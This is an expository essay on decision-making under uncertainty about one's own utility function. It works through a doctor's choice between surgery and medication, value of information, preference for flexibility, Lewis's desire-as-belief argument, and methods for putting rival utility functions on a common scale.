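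The proof assumes that the probabilities of the outcomes are the same under every candidate, which can be false. Suppose a new drug leads to partial recovery in half of all cases and death in the rest, but people who cope well with disability tend to respond better to it. The patient's chance of surviving on the drug is 80% if partial recovery is worth 0.9 to him and 20% if it is worth 0.4. The drug's expected expected utility is then 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.40. The colleague, who multiplies 0.65 by the overall survival rate of 50%, gets 0.325.

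We can restore a single fixed utility function by describing the outcomes in more detail. Partial recovery for a patient who values it at 0.9 and partial recovery for a patient who values it at 0.4 then count as different outcomes. The doctor knows the utility of every outcome and is uncertain only about which one will occur.

In *Moral uncertainty*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky describes a case in which nobody can ever find out which candidate utility function is right. A fair quantum coin lands inside a sealed box, and explosives then destroy it. An agent's utility function is $U_1$ if the coin landed heads and $U_2$ if it landed tails. If the agent believes that it can never find out which, it will behave from then on as if its utility function were $0.5\,U_1+0.5\,U_2$. Yudkowsky concludes that this kind of uncertainty functions as uncertainty only if some conceivable observation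 could resolve it.

This is correct about the agent's behaviour, but there may still be something to be uncertain about. The coin did land one way or the other. Likewise, if the patient dies in surgery without waking, a realist about utility can say there was a fact about which treatment suited him better, even though nobody will learn it.

### When the doctor can ask first

Now suppose that the patient will wake in an hour and that waiting will not harm him. If he turns out to value partial recovery at 0.9, the doctor will give him medication, which is then worth 0.9. If he values it at 0.4, the doctor will operate, which is worth 0.7. The two answers are equally likely, so the plan to wait and ask has an expected value of 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.8. The best the doctor can do without asking is 0.7. The value of information is how much a chooser's expected utility rises if they can learn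 something before choosing, and here it is 0.1. When the answer will reveal the right candidate, the general formula is

$$\sum_j q_j\max_A EU_j(A)-\max_A\sum_j q_j\,EU_j(A)$$

where $EU_j(A)$ is the expected utility of $A$ according to candidate $j$. The result cannot be negative, because the doctor is free to ignore the answer. It is zero only if some single option is best, or equal best, under every candidate that might be right.

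Waiting can be worthwhile even if it is dangerous. If the patient has a 12.5% chance of dying before he wakes, waiting has an expected utility of 0.875 × 0.8 = 0.7, the same as operating immediately. If the risk is any lower, the doctor should wait.

The colleague who is certain that partial recovery is worth 0.65 thinks the patient's answer cannot make medication better than surgery, so even a small risk from waiting is a reason to operate now. The doctor and the colleague agree about every treatment when there is nothing to learn, but they disagree once one of them can ask the patient. In an example from Yudkowsky, an agent values cake at €8 if Lee Harvey Oswald shot John F. Kennedy and at €10 if he did not, so it has a reason to study political history before buying cake.

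Imperfect evidence is worth less. Suppose that the patient cannot speak but has a sister who is right about what he wants 80% of the time under either hypothesis. If she says 0.9, the doctor's probability for the first hypothesis rises to 0.8, and medication is worth 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.8. If she says 0.4, the doctor operates for 0.7. The average is 0.75, so consulting her is worth 0.05 more than operating without asking. If she were right only 60% of the time, medication would be worth just 0.7 even after she said 0.9, the same as surgery, so her opinion would be worth nothing. Asking also helps the doctor less when other evidence has made one hypothesis nearly certain.

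Information about the world can be valued in the same way. If a scan showed whether the patient would survive surgery, the doctor could operate if so and give medication otherwise. With partial recovery valued at 0.65 on average, that plan is worth 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.65 = 0.895, compared with 0.7 for operating without the scan, so the scan is worth 0.195. The doctor can compare the scan with the conversation and choose whichever is worth more.

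### Keeping options open

The figure of 0.8 is also the value of having both treatments available when the answer arrives. With surgery alone the value would be 0.7, and with medication alone it would be 0.65. Economists have also reasoned in the other direction, inferring a person's uncertainty about her future tastes from how much she values keeping her options open.

The economist David Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, studied people who choose a menu now and will choose one item from it later. A diner might reserve a table months ahead, for example. If she knew what she would want on the night, she would value each menu by its best dish, and a menu with both steak and salad would be no better than one that offered only her favourite of the two. So if she strictly prefers the longer menu to each of the shorter ones, she is acting as though she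 were unsure what she will want. Kreps proved that if a person's preferences among menus meet some weak conditions, one of which is that a menu is at least as good as any part of it, there are possible future tastes $s$ and utilities $U(b,s)$ such that she ranks every menu $x$ by

$$V(x)=\sum_s\max_{b\in x}U(b,s)$$

For each taste she might have, we take the best dish $b$ on the menu and then add up the results. Later versions write the probability of each taste separately, as $\mu(s)$:

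$$V(x)=\sum_s\mu(s)\max_{b\in x}U(b,s)$$

Suppose the diner will be either hungry or not very hungry:

| Mood | Probability | Steak | Salad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hungry | 0.5 | 10 | 4 |
| Not very hungry | 0.5 | 2 | 6 |

A menu with only steak is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 2 = 6, and one with only salad is worth 5. A menu with both is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 6 = 8, because she will order steak when hungry and salad otherwise.

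We started this table with the moods, but Kreps started with the ranking of menus and derived the moods from it, just as von Neumann and Morgenstern derived utilities from a ranking of gambles. The moods are therefore open to the same dispute about whether they describe the diner's mind or only her choices. They are also far less definite than those utilities.

To show that different sets of future tastes can explain the same preferences over menus, Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, in *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space* (2001), considered someone who always prefers a longer menu to a shorter one and is indifferent between menus of equal length. Suppose the dishes are steak, salad and fish, and a menu's total is the sum, across her possible moods, of the value of the best dish on it. One explanation is that she will crave exactly one dish and not care about the other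 two. If the dish she craves is worth 1 in each mood and the others 0, a menu's total is the number of dishes on it. But she might instead rank steak over fish over salad, salad over steak over fish, or fish over salad over steak. If her first choice is worth 3, her second 2 and her third 1, every menu with one dish totals 6, every menu with two totals 8, and the full menu totals 9. Both explanations put the menus in the same order, although they have no future taste in common.

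Dekel and colleagues solved this problem by putting gambles on the menu. Suppose the diner can order either steak or a coin toss between salad and fish, and the restaurant adds a second coin toss, between steak and salad. If she will crave a single dish, the addition is useless, because she can already order steak when she wants it, and the first toss already gives her an even chance of salad. But if on the night she values salad at 3, steak at 2 and fish at 1, the new toss is worth 2.5, while steak and the old toss are each worth only 2. So a diner will prefer the longer menu if she has complete rankings, but not if she only ever craves a single dish.

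They proved that the set of possible future tastes is unique as long as each taste obeys expected utility theory. The main condition on the diner's preferences is that being allowed to randomise among the items on a menu makes the menu neither better nor worse. They could also drop the requirement that adding items never makes a menu worse. Somebody who fears temptation may prefer a menu without dessert, and their formula can represent this preference because it lets some of her future tastes count against a menu. They took no position on whether the diner foresees these tastes or only behaves as if she did.

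### Likely tastes and strong tastes

Even when the set of future tastes is unique, the ranking of menus does not reveal how likely each taste is. In the table, the diner was hungry half the time. Here is another description of her:

| Mood | Probability | Steak | Salad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hungry | 0.2 | 25 | 10 |
| Not very hungry | 0.8 | 1.25 | 3.75 |

The steak menu is still worth 0.2 × 25 + 0.8 × 1.25 = 6, the salad menu 5, and the menu with both 8. Every other menu also keeps its value, because the formula uses only the product of a mood's probability and its utilities. We can multiply the utilities in one mood by any positive number if we divide its probability by the same number and then rescale all the probabilities to add up to 1. Someone who sees only her choice of restaurants therefore can't tell whether she expects to be hungry often or expects to care a great deal on the rare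 occasions when she is. Sadowski (2013), in *Contingent preference for flexibility*, notes that the standard models cannot separate tastes from beliefs, and proposes to separate them by letting the choice of menu depend on observable circumstances.

Ahn and Sarver (2013), in *Preference for Flexibility and Random Choice*, use what she orders later to separate probability from utility. If she orders steak from the full menu on half of all nights, she is hungry on half of them. Her orders alone don't show how much each mood matters, because a hungry diner orders steak whether she prefers it slightly or intensely. But her ranking of menus gives the products of probability and utility, so we can divide out the probabilities. The resulting utilities have the same unit in every mood and a separate zero point for each. It then makes sense to say that having steak instead of salad when she is hungry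 matters to her one and a half times as much as having salad instead of steak when she is not (a difference of 6 against 4 in the first table).

Two conditions connect the stages. If adding a dish makes her prefer the menu in advance, she must sometimes order that dish. Conversely, if she sometimes orders a dish, and not merely to break a tie, adding it must have made her prefer the menu in advance. A diner who violates only the second condition orders dishes she had seen no point in having available. Ahn and Sarver interpret her as having overlooked some of her future tastes entirely. How often she orders those dishes still shows how likely those tastes are, but not how strong they are, because she never gave up anything in advance to have the dishes available.

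Their method works only if the diner judges the odds of her future tastes correctly. Suppose she believes she will be hungry on 20% of nights, with the utilities in the second table, but is hungry on half of them. She ranks menus exactly as before and orders steak half the time, so she meets both conditions. The theorem then assigns her the first table, which is wrong about what she believes and how much she cares. Ahn and Sarver acknowledge that they favor the description in which beliefs match the frequency of later choices. They defend this as a more natural benchmark than the usual assumption that utilities are the same in every state of the world.

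### Utilities that vary with the state of the world

Savage's theorem builds in that usual assumption. Without it, a person's choices no longer determine her probabilities. Let an act lead to outcome $o_s$ in state $s$, and let the utility of an outcome depend on the state as well, so that the act is worth $\sum_s p(s)\,u(o_s,s)$. Pick any other probabilities $r(s)$, making sure that none of them is zero. Then

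$$\sum_s p(s)\,u(o_s,s)=\sum_s r(s)\left[\frac{p(s)}{r(s)}\,u(o_s,s)\right]$$

The expression in square brackets is another utility function that depends on the state. The new probabilities and utilities give every act the same value as the old ones, so they imply the same preferences.

A farmer might prefer a ticket that pays $1,000 in a drought to one that pays $1,000 if there is no drought. She may think the two equally likely but value any sum of money 1.5 times as much in a drought. If the $1,000 is worth 30 to her in a drought and 20 otherwise, the tickets are worth 15 and 10. Or she may put the chance of a drought at 60% and value the money at 25 either way, which gives the tickets the same values. Savage's theorem assigns her the 60%, because only that description gives money the same utility in both states. If she actually prefers the first ticket because money matters more to her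 in a drought, the 60% misrepresents her beliefs.

The doctor's problem has the same structure if we treat each hypothesis about the patient as a state of the world. An observer cannot distinguish a doctor who thinks the hypotheses equally likely from one who gives the first a probability of 0.8 but counts each unit of utility under it for only a quarter as much. The second doctor's weights are 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.2 for the first hypothesis and 0.2 × 1 = 0.2 for the other, so the hypotheses count equally for both doctors. Even their willingness to wait for an answer would not distinguish them, because the value of waiting depends on the same products.

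Uncertainty about utilities is harder to measure from a person's choices than most other uncertainty. To measure how likely someone thinks rain is, we can offer her bets with a prize that she values equally in rain and in sunshine. But candidate utility functions assign different values to prizes, so to measure her confidence in each candidate, we must first find a prize whose value does not depend on which one is right. Ahn and Sarver mention a proposal by the economist Pablo Schenone to use money, on the assumption that its utility is the same in every state. This assumption is reasonable for a doctor who bets a few dollars on what the patient will say, but harder to justify for a person who is unsure how much money matters to her.

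### Is wanting something the same as believing it good?

We have been treating "partial recovery is worth 0.9" as a claim the doctor can believe to some degree, and assuming that how much the doctor favours a treatment should follow from such beliefs. In 1988 David Lewis argued that the simplest version of this idea, which he called the desire-as-belief thesis, is inconsistent. The thesis is that a rational person desires something exactly to the degree that she believes it to be good. It challenges the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume, who held that no belief rationally requires a desire.

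Lewis used Richard Jeffrey's version of decision theory, which assigns probabilities and desirabilities to propositions. The desirability of a proposition is the average desirability of the ways in which it could be true, weighted by how likely each is if the proposition is true. For instance, the desirability of "The patient has surgery" is 0.7, the expected utility we already have for it. *Desire Beyond Belief* (Hájek and Pettit 2004) recounts two proofs by Lewis. The second, from 1996, is simpler. Let $A$ be any proposition, let $G$ be the proposition that $A$ is good, and measure desirability from 0 to 1.

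1. According to the thesis, the desirability of $A$ equals the probability of $G$, and continues to do so whatever the person learns.
2. Learning that $A$ is true does not change how desirable $A$ is. Philosophers call this assumption Invariance.
3. If she learned $A$, her probability for $G$ would become the probability of $G$ given $A$. By step 1 this would equal the new desirability of $A$, which by step 2 is the same as the old one. So the probability of $G$ given $A$ must already equal the probability of $G$.
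4. This equality cannot survive everything she might learn. Suppose that $A$ and $G$ each have a probability of 1/2 and are independent, so that the four combinations of true and false have a probability of 1/4 each. She now learns that at least one of the two is true. Three combinations remain, with a probability of 1/3 each. The probability of $G$ is now 2/3, but the probability of $G$ given $A$ is still 1/2.

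After this news, the thesis and Invariance together require $A$ to have a desirability of both 2/3 and 1/2. Hájek and Pettit note that it does not help to weaken the thesis so that desire only approximates belief or is proportional to it, because the gap between the two values can be large.

The problem also arises for people who don't believe in objective values. *Desire, Expectation and Invariance* (2015) points out that $G$ could also be the proposition that $A$ would satisfy the person's own considered desires. If Lewis is right, even someone who thinks that value depends entirely on what she wants cannot always desire things exactly to the degree that she expects them to satisfy her.

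### Replies to Lewis

In *Desire, belief and expectation*, Broome (1991) replied that nobody needs the thesis Lewis refuted. A rational person desires something to the extent of its expected goodness, and this is consistent with decision theory whether or not Hume was right. The thesis Lewis attacked allows only two possibilities, that something is good or that it is not. But the doctor is unsure how good partial recovery is, and 0.65 is an average of 0.9 and 0.4, not the probability that partial recovery is good. If utilities measure goodness, Broome's rule is the formula for expected expected utility.

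But degrees of goodness alone don't remove the difficulty. We can repeat Lewis's steps with the average of 0.9 and 0.4 in place of the probability of $G$. Invariance then requires this average to stay the same if we suppose that $A$ is true, and some news will break that equality too. *Desire, Expectation and Invariance* defends Broome's view on the condition that the content of propositions about value is not fixed, and it also rejects Invariance. Jeffrey's desirabilities can measure how welcome a piece of news would be, and something is no longer news once the person knows it.

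In the surgery example, the doctor expects 0.7 from the operation, so news that the patient has fully recovered would be worth 0.3 more than expected. Once the doctor knows this, hearing it again is worth nothing. Measured this way, the desirability of recovery falls from 0.3 to 0, and Invariance is false. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz derives Invariance from Jeffrey's theory by keeping the values of the basic possibilities fixed, so that full recovery is worth 1 before and after the news. Both calculations are correct because they use scales with different zero points. The zero point of the first scale moves whenever the doctor learns something, but moving it does not affect how the doctor ranks the treatments. Rejecting Invariance does not save the original thesis either, because *Desire, Expectation and Invariance* refutes, without assuming Invariance, every version with only two levels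 of goodness.

Hájek and Pettit try to avoid Lewis's result by appealing to the meaning of "good". Lewis's proof needs $G$ to be the same proposition before and after the person learns something. But on some theories, what "good" means depends on the speaker's state of mind. If "$A$ is good" means "I approve of $A$", its content can change with the speaker's attitudes, and the proof fails. The same is true of "right" if the right act is the one that maximises expected goodness as the agent judges it. Lewis had foreseen this reply and thought it too easy, because for almost any pattern of desires we can find some proposition whose probability matches the strength of each desire, but we have no reason to think that it is the proposition that the thing is objectively good. Hájek and Pettit answer that their reply can succeed even if it is easy.

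Their reply would not help the doctor much. To calculate that asking was worth 0.1, we had to assume that the question stayed the same while the evidence changed. If "partial recovery is worth 0.9" meant one thing before the patient spoke and another afterwards, his answer could not confirm what the doctor had suspected. Disagreement raises a similar worry, because two people who each report their own approval do not contradict each other. Hájek and Pettit suggest that if people assume their minds work alike, a difference in approval is a sign that one of them has formed an attitude badly. They can discuss that, but they still have no shared proposition on which evidence can accumulate.

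Bradley and List (2009), in *Desire-as-belief revisited*, keep the meaning of "good" fixed and question the kind of news in step 4. They divide each possible world into a non-evaluative part, which covers facts like whether the patient survives, and an evaluative part, which covers what is good. They assume that the probability of a world is the product of the probabilities of its two parts. If $A$ is purely non-evaluative and $G$ purely evaluative, the equality in step 3 holds, and it still holds after the person learns any number of non-evaluative facts. The news that at least one of $A$ and $G$ is true mixes the two kinds of fact, so it is unsurprising if it changes an evaluation. Many philosophers think that the evaluative facts depend entirely on the non-evaluative ones, so the two parts cannot combine freely. Bradley and List reply that someone who doesn't know which moral theory is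 correct must still take many combinations seriously.

Their construction shows that the thesis and Invariance can both be true, but only if no ordinary fact is evidence about value. What the patient says when he wakes is an ordinary fact. If it were not evidence about how good partial recovery would be for him, asking him would be pointless, and his answer would not change the doctor's average of 0.65. The doctor would then behave like the agent with the destroyed coin, unless a moral argument changed that average. This may correctly describe a person who wonders whether pleasure is the only good thing, but it does not describe a doctor who wonders what this patient cares about.

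Bradley and List point out that three claims cannot all be true: desire always matches belief about what is desirable; learning that something is true never changes how much one desires it (Invariance); and whether a thing is true is sometimes correlated with whether it is desirable. Hume's followers can give up the first claim. People who want to keep it can deny the correlations or, where these are undeniable, give up Invariance. Bradley and List do not claim that facts and values are always independent.

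There is a way to keep beliefs about value even where the correlations are undeniable. Lewis's 1996 argument splits the thesis into two equations. One makes the desirability of $A$ equal to the probability that $A$ is good given that $A$ is true, and the other makes that probability equal to the probability that $A$ is good. Lewis blames the second equation. We can therefore drop it, keep the first, and follow Broome in allowing for degrees of goodness:

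$$V(A)=\sum_g g\,P(A\text{ is good to degree }g\mid A)$$

This is Jeffrey's average, as long as $A$ is desirable to degree $g$ whenever it is true and good to degree $g$. It also satisfies Invariance on Schwarz's fixed scale, because someone who learns $A$ already has the probabilities the formula uses.

The drug that works best for people who cope well with disability shows why the condition matters. Before treatment, the two hypotheses about the patient are equally likely. But if he survives on the drug, the chance that he values partial recovery at 0.9 is 80%, so partial recovery would be worth 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.80. His chance of surviving is 50%, so the drug is worth 0.40, as the full calculation found. The colleague's figure of 0.325 was too low because it gave the two possible values equal weight, even though the higher one is more likely if the patient survives.

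## How can rival utility functions be averaged?

When the doctor averaged over the two hypotheses about the patient, surgery scored 0.7 and medication 0.65. We had set death at 0 and full recovery at 1 under both hypotheses, but nothing about the patient required this. Suppose we double the utilities under the first hypothesis, so that partial recovery is worth 1.8 and full recovery 2. Doubling is a positive affine transformation, so a patient who fits the first hypothesis would still rank every treatment as before. But medication now averages 0.5 × 1.8 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 1.1 and surgery 0.5 × 1.4 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 1.05, so the doctor should choose medication, despite having learned nothing new about the patient or the treatments.

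If we multiply the first candidate by some other positive number $k$, medication is better than surgery by $0.2k$ under the first hypothesis and worse by 0.3 under the second. The hypotheses are equally likely, so medication has the higher average whenever $k$ is above 1.5. Adding a constant to one candidate doesn't affect the ranking, because it changes every treatment's average by the same amount. The candidates therefore need a common unit but not a common zero point. A common scale is a rule that fixes the size of one candidate's unit in terms of another's.

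The choice of unit can matter far more than this. A participant in the online discussion *Is there a difference between uncertainty over your utility function and uncertainty over outcomes?* considers two equally likely hypotheses. Under the first, human and chicken lives have the same value, and under the second, a human life is worth a million times as much as a chicken's. If we give a human life the value 1 under both, a chicken's life is worth either 1 or a millionth, which averages to about 0.5, so a human is worth about two chickens. If we instead give a chicken's life the value 1 under both, a human life is worth either 1 or 1,000,000, so a human is worth about 500,000 chickens on average.

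In *On the Foundations of Expected Expected Utility*, Boutilier (2003) warns that choices made by averaging depend on how we happen to represent each candidate utility function. He uses the axioms of decision theory to look for conditions under which averaging gives sensible results. The axioms don't fix the unit of each candidate's utility scale, so averaging also requires a way to compare utility differences between candidates.

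Most of the literature on such comparisons is about people who are unsure which moral theory is true, but the problem of units is the same. *Uncertain Values* (Riedener 2021) asks what the comparisons could mean. If somebody says that saving Edward's life is 3.7 times as good as saving Charlotte's, we do not understand the number until she explains it, perhaps by saying that saving ten people like Edward is as good as saving thirty-seven people like Charlotte. That explanation works within one theory of value, but it is much less clear what would explain a comparison between two theories. Riedener cites Edward Gracely, James Hudson and Broome among the philosophers who doubt that such comparisons generally make sense, though others have proposed ways to make them.

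### Equal ranges

The simplest rule gives the best outcome under each candidate a utility of 1 and the worst a utility of 0:

$$\hat u_j(o)=\frac{u_j(o)-u_j(\text{worst})}{u_j(\text{best})-u_j(\text{worst})}$$

If each candidate utility function is rescaled so that its best outcome is 1 and its worst is 0, doubling its original values changes nothing, because the factor of 2 cancels. No candidate gains influence just because someone wrote it down in large numbers. *Minimax regret based elicitation of generalized additive utilities* (2012), which deals with programs that choose on a user's behalf, describes this scaling as customary. Relative utilitarianism, a theory of social choice, scales the utility functions of a society's members in the same way. *Belief-Averaged Relative Utilitarianism* (2020) extends that theory to people with different beliefs.

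For the patient's three outcomes, the rule gives the scale we started with, and the doctor operates. But *Utility Elicitation as a Classification Problem* (2013) objects that the worst outcome in a set need not have the same value for every person. The result also depends on which outcomes we include, even those that cannot happen. Suppose we add a life of constant severe pain, which neither treatment can cause. Under the first hypothesis, the patient thinks it exactly as bad as death, so that candidate stays the same. Under the second, he thinks it so much worse that death lies halfway between it and full recovery. The second candidate now assigns 0 to constant pain, 0.5 to death, 0.7 to partial recovery and 1 to full recovery. Surgery is worth 0.7 under the first hypothesis and 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.85 under the second, an average of 0.775. Medication is worth 0.9 under the first and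 0.7 under the second, an average of 0.8, so the doctor now chooses medication.

Ted Lockhart (2000) instead treats the difference between the best and worst available options as equally large under every theory, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* explains. If medication and surgery are the only options, medication gets 1 and surgery 0 under the first hypothesis, and the reverse under the second. Both average 0.5, so the doctor has no reason to prefer either. With only two options, this rule always favours the one more likely to be better, regardless of how much is at stake under each hypothesis.

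Adding a bad option can break the tie in either direction. Suppose the doctor could also leave the patient untreated, which means certain death and is worth 0 under both hypotheses. Surgery now gets 0.7/0.9 ≈ 0.78 under the first hypothesis and 1 under the second, an average of 0.89. Medication gets 1 and 0.4/0.7 ≈ 0.57, an average of 0.79, so the doctor should operate. Suppose the third option is instead an inferior drug with an 80% chance of partial recovery and a 20% chance of death. It is worth 0.72 under the first hypothesis and 0.32 under the second, less than medication under both. But it widens the range under the second hypothesis, so medication gets (0.4 − 0.32)/(0.7 − 0.32) ≈ 0.21 there instead of 0. Medication now averages 0.61 and surgery still averages 0.5.

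A rule that changes the exchange rate from one choice to the next can also lead someone to do worse on every theory she takes seriously. The Stanford Encyclopedia attributes this objection to Andrew Sepielli, and it is easy to construct a case. Let two theories be equally likely, and measure each in some fixed unit of its own:

| Option | First theory | Second theory |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 |
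| B | 0 | 1 |
| C | −100 | 0 |

Once we equalise the ranges, A scores 1 on the first theory and 0 on the second, an average of 0.5. B scores 100/110 ≈ 0.91 and 1, an average of about 0.95, so she chooses B. She then faces a second choice in which the theories have swapped places, and for the same reason takes the option originally worth 1 on the first theory and 0 on the second. On the original scales, she gains 1 on each theory over the two choices, but would have gained 10 on each by choosing A and its counterpart.

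She could avoid this by equalising the ranges once, over all possible options, but this doesn't work for theories that have no best or worst option. Classical utilitarianism, for example, counts total welfare, which has no upper limit, so its range can't be set equal to 1.

### Equal variances

Owen Cotton-Barratt, William MacAskill and Toby Ord (2020) proposed scaling each theory's utility function to have the same variance over all possible options. The variance is the average squared distance from the mean, and its square root is the standard deviation, so each utility function is divided by its standard deviation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the aim is to give each theory influence in proportion to its probability. The variance depends on every option, not only the best and worst, and it can be finite even for some theories without a best or worst option.

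To apply the rule to the patient, let the options be certain death, certain partial recovery and certain full recovery, weighted equally. The standard deviation of their utilities is about 0.45 under the first hypothesis and 0.41 under the second. Dividing by these gives medication an advantage of 0.2/0.45 ≈ 0.44 under the first hypothesis and surgery an advantage of 0.3/0.41 ≈ 0.73 under the second, so the doctor should operate.

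The weights were arbitrary, though, and an analyst can often change the answer by choosing different ones. If we give death a weight of 2% and the other two outcomes 49% each, perhaps because few such patients die, the standard deviations are about 0.14 and 0.31. The first is small because the first candidate's utilities for partial and full recovery are close together and death now has little weight. Medication's advantage is now 0.2/0.14 ≈ 1.4 and surgery's is 0.3/0.31 ≈ 0.96, so the doctor should choose medication. The Stanford Encyclopedia's main objection to equal variances is that there may be no principled way to assign such weights to infinitely many possible options.

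### A shared yardstick

We can also look for something that matters equally under every candidate utility function and measure everything else against it. Money is an obvious choice. Suppose the patient would pay $6,000 under the first hypothesis, and $3,000 under the second, to shift one percentage point of probability from death to full recovery. One unit of utility is then worth $600,000 under the first hypothesis and $300,000 under the second. Medication's advantage is 0.2 × $600,000 = $120,000 and surgery's is 0.3 × $300,000 = $90,000, so the doctor should choose medication. Measuring in money doubles the first utility function relative to the second because the patient would pay twice as much for the same change under the first hypothesis.

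But a patient may offer more money because he cares less about money. If a dollar matters half as much to him under the first hypothesis as under the second, $120,000 under the first is equivalent to only $60,000 under the second, and surgery is better.

*Is there a difference between uncertainty over your utility function and uncertainty over outcomes?* presents a debate about how to average rival utility functions. One participant suggests asking how much we would pay to save a human life under each hypothesis. Another objects that this only replaces the chicken with the dollar as the unit of value. The reply is that the underlying measure is the chooser's own effort, and ultimately her pleasure and pain, which she experiences directly, unlike the number of dead chickens in the world.

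This reply has some merit, since an hour of hard work feels the same to her whether or not chickens matter as much as people. But she still has to decide how many hours a life is worth under each hypothesis. If she would give 1,000 hours for a human life under either, a human is worth about two chickens. If she would give one hour for a chicken under either, then on the second hypothesis a human life is worth a million hours, or 114 years of continuous work. Measuring by effort helps if she finds one of these answers more credible than the other, but she has to use her own judgement to decide that. Another participant suggests that equal ranges are a formal version of measuring by effort, since the range shows how much a person could achieve for a goal if she dedicated herself entirely to it.

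Moral philosophers look for a common unit of value in whatever the rival theories share. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone is sure that welfare has value but unsure whether beauty does. It is natural for her to hold the value of a unit of welfare fixed and treat the value of beauty as the only unknown. This approach is little help to someone torn between utilitarianism and Kant's ethics, which share no such unit. Harris (2021) concludes in *Normative Uncertainty and Information Value* that we can only sometimes compare value across moral theories.

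The doctor may be able to use this method. If he knows how much the patient dreads death and is unsure only how well the patient would cope with disability, the difference between death and full recovery is the same under both hypotheses. The original scale is then right, and surgery has the higher average. If he instead knows how well the patient would cope with disability but is unsure how much the patient dreads death, the difference between partial and full recovery is the same under both. That difference is 0.1 on the first candidate and 0.6 on the second, so we have to multiply the first candidate by 6. Medication now averages (5.4 + 0.4)/2 = 2.9 and surgery (4.2 + 0.7)/2 = 2.45. The figures of 0.9 and 0.4 and the probability of each hypothesis are correct in both cases. The choice of treatment depends on why the doctor was uncertain, and neither utility function contains that information.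 Similarly, in the example of the humans and chickens, we get two chickens if the value of a chicken is in doubt and 500,000 if the value of a human is.

A bolder view is that there is a single scale of value, on which every theory places each option. Uncertainty between theories is then uncertainty about an option's position on the scale. On this view, a theory and a copy of it with all the values doubled are rivals, although they imply the same choices. The Stanford Encyclopedia questions whether that makes sense, and how anyone could get evidence for one over the other. A realist about utility can answer that strength of desire is a real quantity, and that there could be evidence of it besides choices. If the patient's family say he has always been terrified of dying, the doctor has some reason to multiply the utilities in the first candidate function. Such evidence is much harder to imagine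 for abstract moral theories.

### Letting the chooser set the scale

Constructivism about utility has a counterpart in the constructivist account of comparisons between theories of value, which Riedener discusses. A constructivist can start from judgements about what to do under uncertainty and derive the scale for these comparisons from them.

We could ask the doctor how likely the first hypothesis would have to be for the two treatments to be equally good. If the answer is 60%, then

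$$0.6\times 0.2k=0.4\times 0.3$$

and $k$ is 1, the original scale. An answer of 50% gives $k=1.5$, and an answer of about 43% gives $k=2$. One such judgement fixes the scale for all other treatments, including ones that are too complicated for the doctor to judge directly.

The economist John Harsanyi used a similar idea to compare the utilities of different people. Dietrich and Jabarian (2021), in *Decision Under Normative Uncertainty*, describe his impartial observer, who does not know which member of society he will turn out to be. The observer has preferences among gambles whose prizes are pairs of an outcome and a person who experiences it. For the doctor, one such pair might be "death, for a patient who values partial recovery at 0.9". If someone's preferences among gambles on such pairs obey the axioms, a single utility function represents all those preferences and fixes the relative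 size of the units.

The method needs no mysterious facts about how theories compare, but it gives less guidance than the others. The doctor wanted the average to find out what to do, but must now say what to do in one case before we can calculate it. Two doctors who answer 60% and 43% will treat this patient differently, and if their answers are all there is to the scale, neither is mistaken. The method also requires probabilities that have a meaning independent of the doctor's choices, because those choices, like the diner's, cannot separate probability from unit. Riedener says the probabilities of theories are among the things we must explain before we can understand what it means to maximise expected value.

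### Several readings of "expected value"

A common scale does not always settle what to average. So far, every candidate utility function has valued a gamble at the average utility of its outcomes. This holds automatically if the utilities come from von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem. But if they measure how good things are, as on Broome's view, someone may think a risky option is worth less than the average value of its results, simply because it is risky. Dietrich and Jabarian show that "maximise expected value" then has several readings, even for someone who is certain how to compare values across theories. They use "valuation" to mean a hypothesis about how much each option is worth.

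They describe four readings, of which three are the most useful here:

- The standard form asks how much the option is worth on each valuation, including any penalty for risk, and averages the answers.
- The ex-post form asks how much each possible outcome is worth on each valuation, and averages over both outcomes and valuations. No penalty for risk enters, because an outcome that has already happened is not risky.
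- The ex-ante form first combines all the uncertainty, about facts and about value, into one gamble over amounts of value. It then asks how much that gamble is worth on each valuation, and averages the answers.

These forms can diverge even when the valuations agree about risk. Dietrich and Jabarian's example has two equally likely valuations that penalise risk in the same way. On each, an even chance of 4 or 0 is worth 1, instead of the average of 2. We can turn the example into a choice between drugs. The first drug has a certain effect, worth 4 on one valuation and 0 on the other. The second has an even chance of producing an outcome worth 4 on both valuations or one worth 0 on both. We can also add a mild remedy that is certain to produce a benefit worth 1.5 on both.

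| Treatment | Standard | Ex-post | Ex-ante |
|---|---|---|---|
| First drug (known effect, disputed value) | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Second drug (unknown effect, agreed value) | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Mild remedy | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

In the standard form, the first drug gets (4 + 0)/2 = 2, because it carries no risk on either valuation. The second drug is risky on both valuations, so the penalty reduces its score to 1. The ex-post form ignores risk and gives both drugs 2. In the ex-ante form, both drugs amount to an even chance of 4 or 0, so both get 1, and the mild remedy is the best choice. The fourth form, which Dietrich and Jabarian call the reverse form, penalises only uncertainty about value. It gives the first drug 1 and the second 2, so it ranks the treatments in the opposite order to the standard form.

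Most authors have assumed the standard form, but its treatment of risk looks odd. If a person is certain that risk is bad, it is not obvious why she should penalise doubt about what a drug does but ignore doubt about what its effect is worth. Dietrich and Jabarian call an approach risk-impartial if it adopts the attitude to risk of the valuations the person finds credible. In this example, only the ex-ante form does so for both kinds of risk. They do not defend risk-impartiality at length, however, and the ex-ante form has the drawback of needing a common zero point as well as a common unit, because it mixes amounts of value from different valuations into one gamble. The standard form needs only the common unit.

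Dietrich and Jabarian prove that all the readings agree if and only if the person is certain that value works as von Neumann and Morgenstern's utilities do, with every gamble worth the average of its outcomes. A doctor can therefore ignore the distinction if she wants to know the patient's preferences and assumes that they obey the axioms. If she wants to know what would be good for the patient, she can ignore it only if Harsanyi was right that von Neumann and Morgenstern's utility is the proper measure of value. Dietrich and Jabarian side with Amartya Sen, who denied this.

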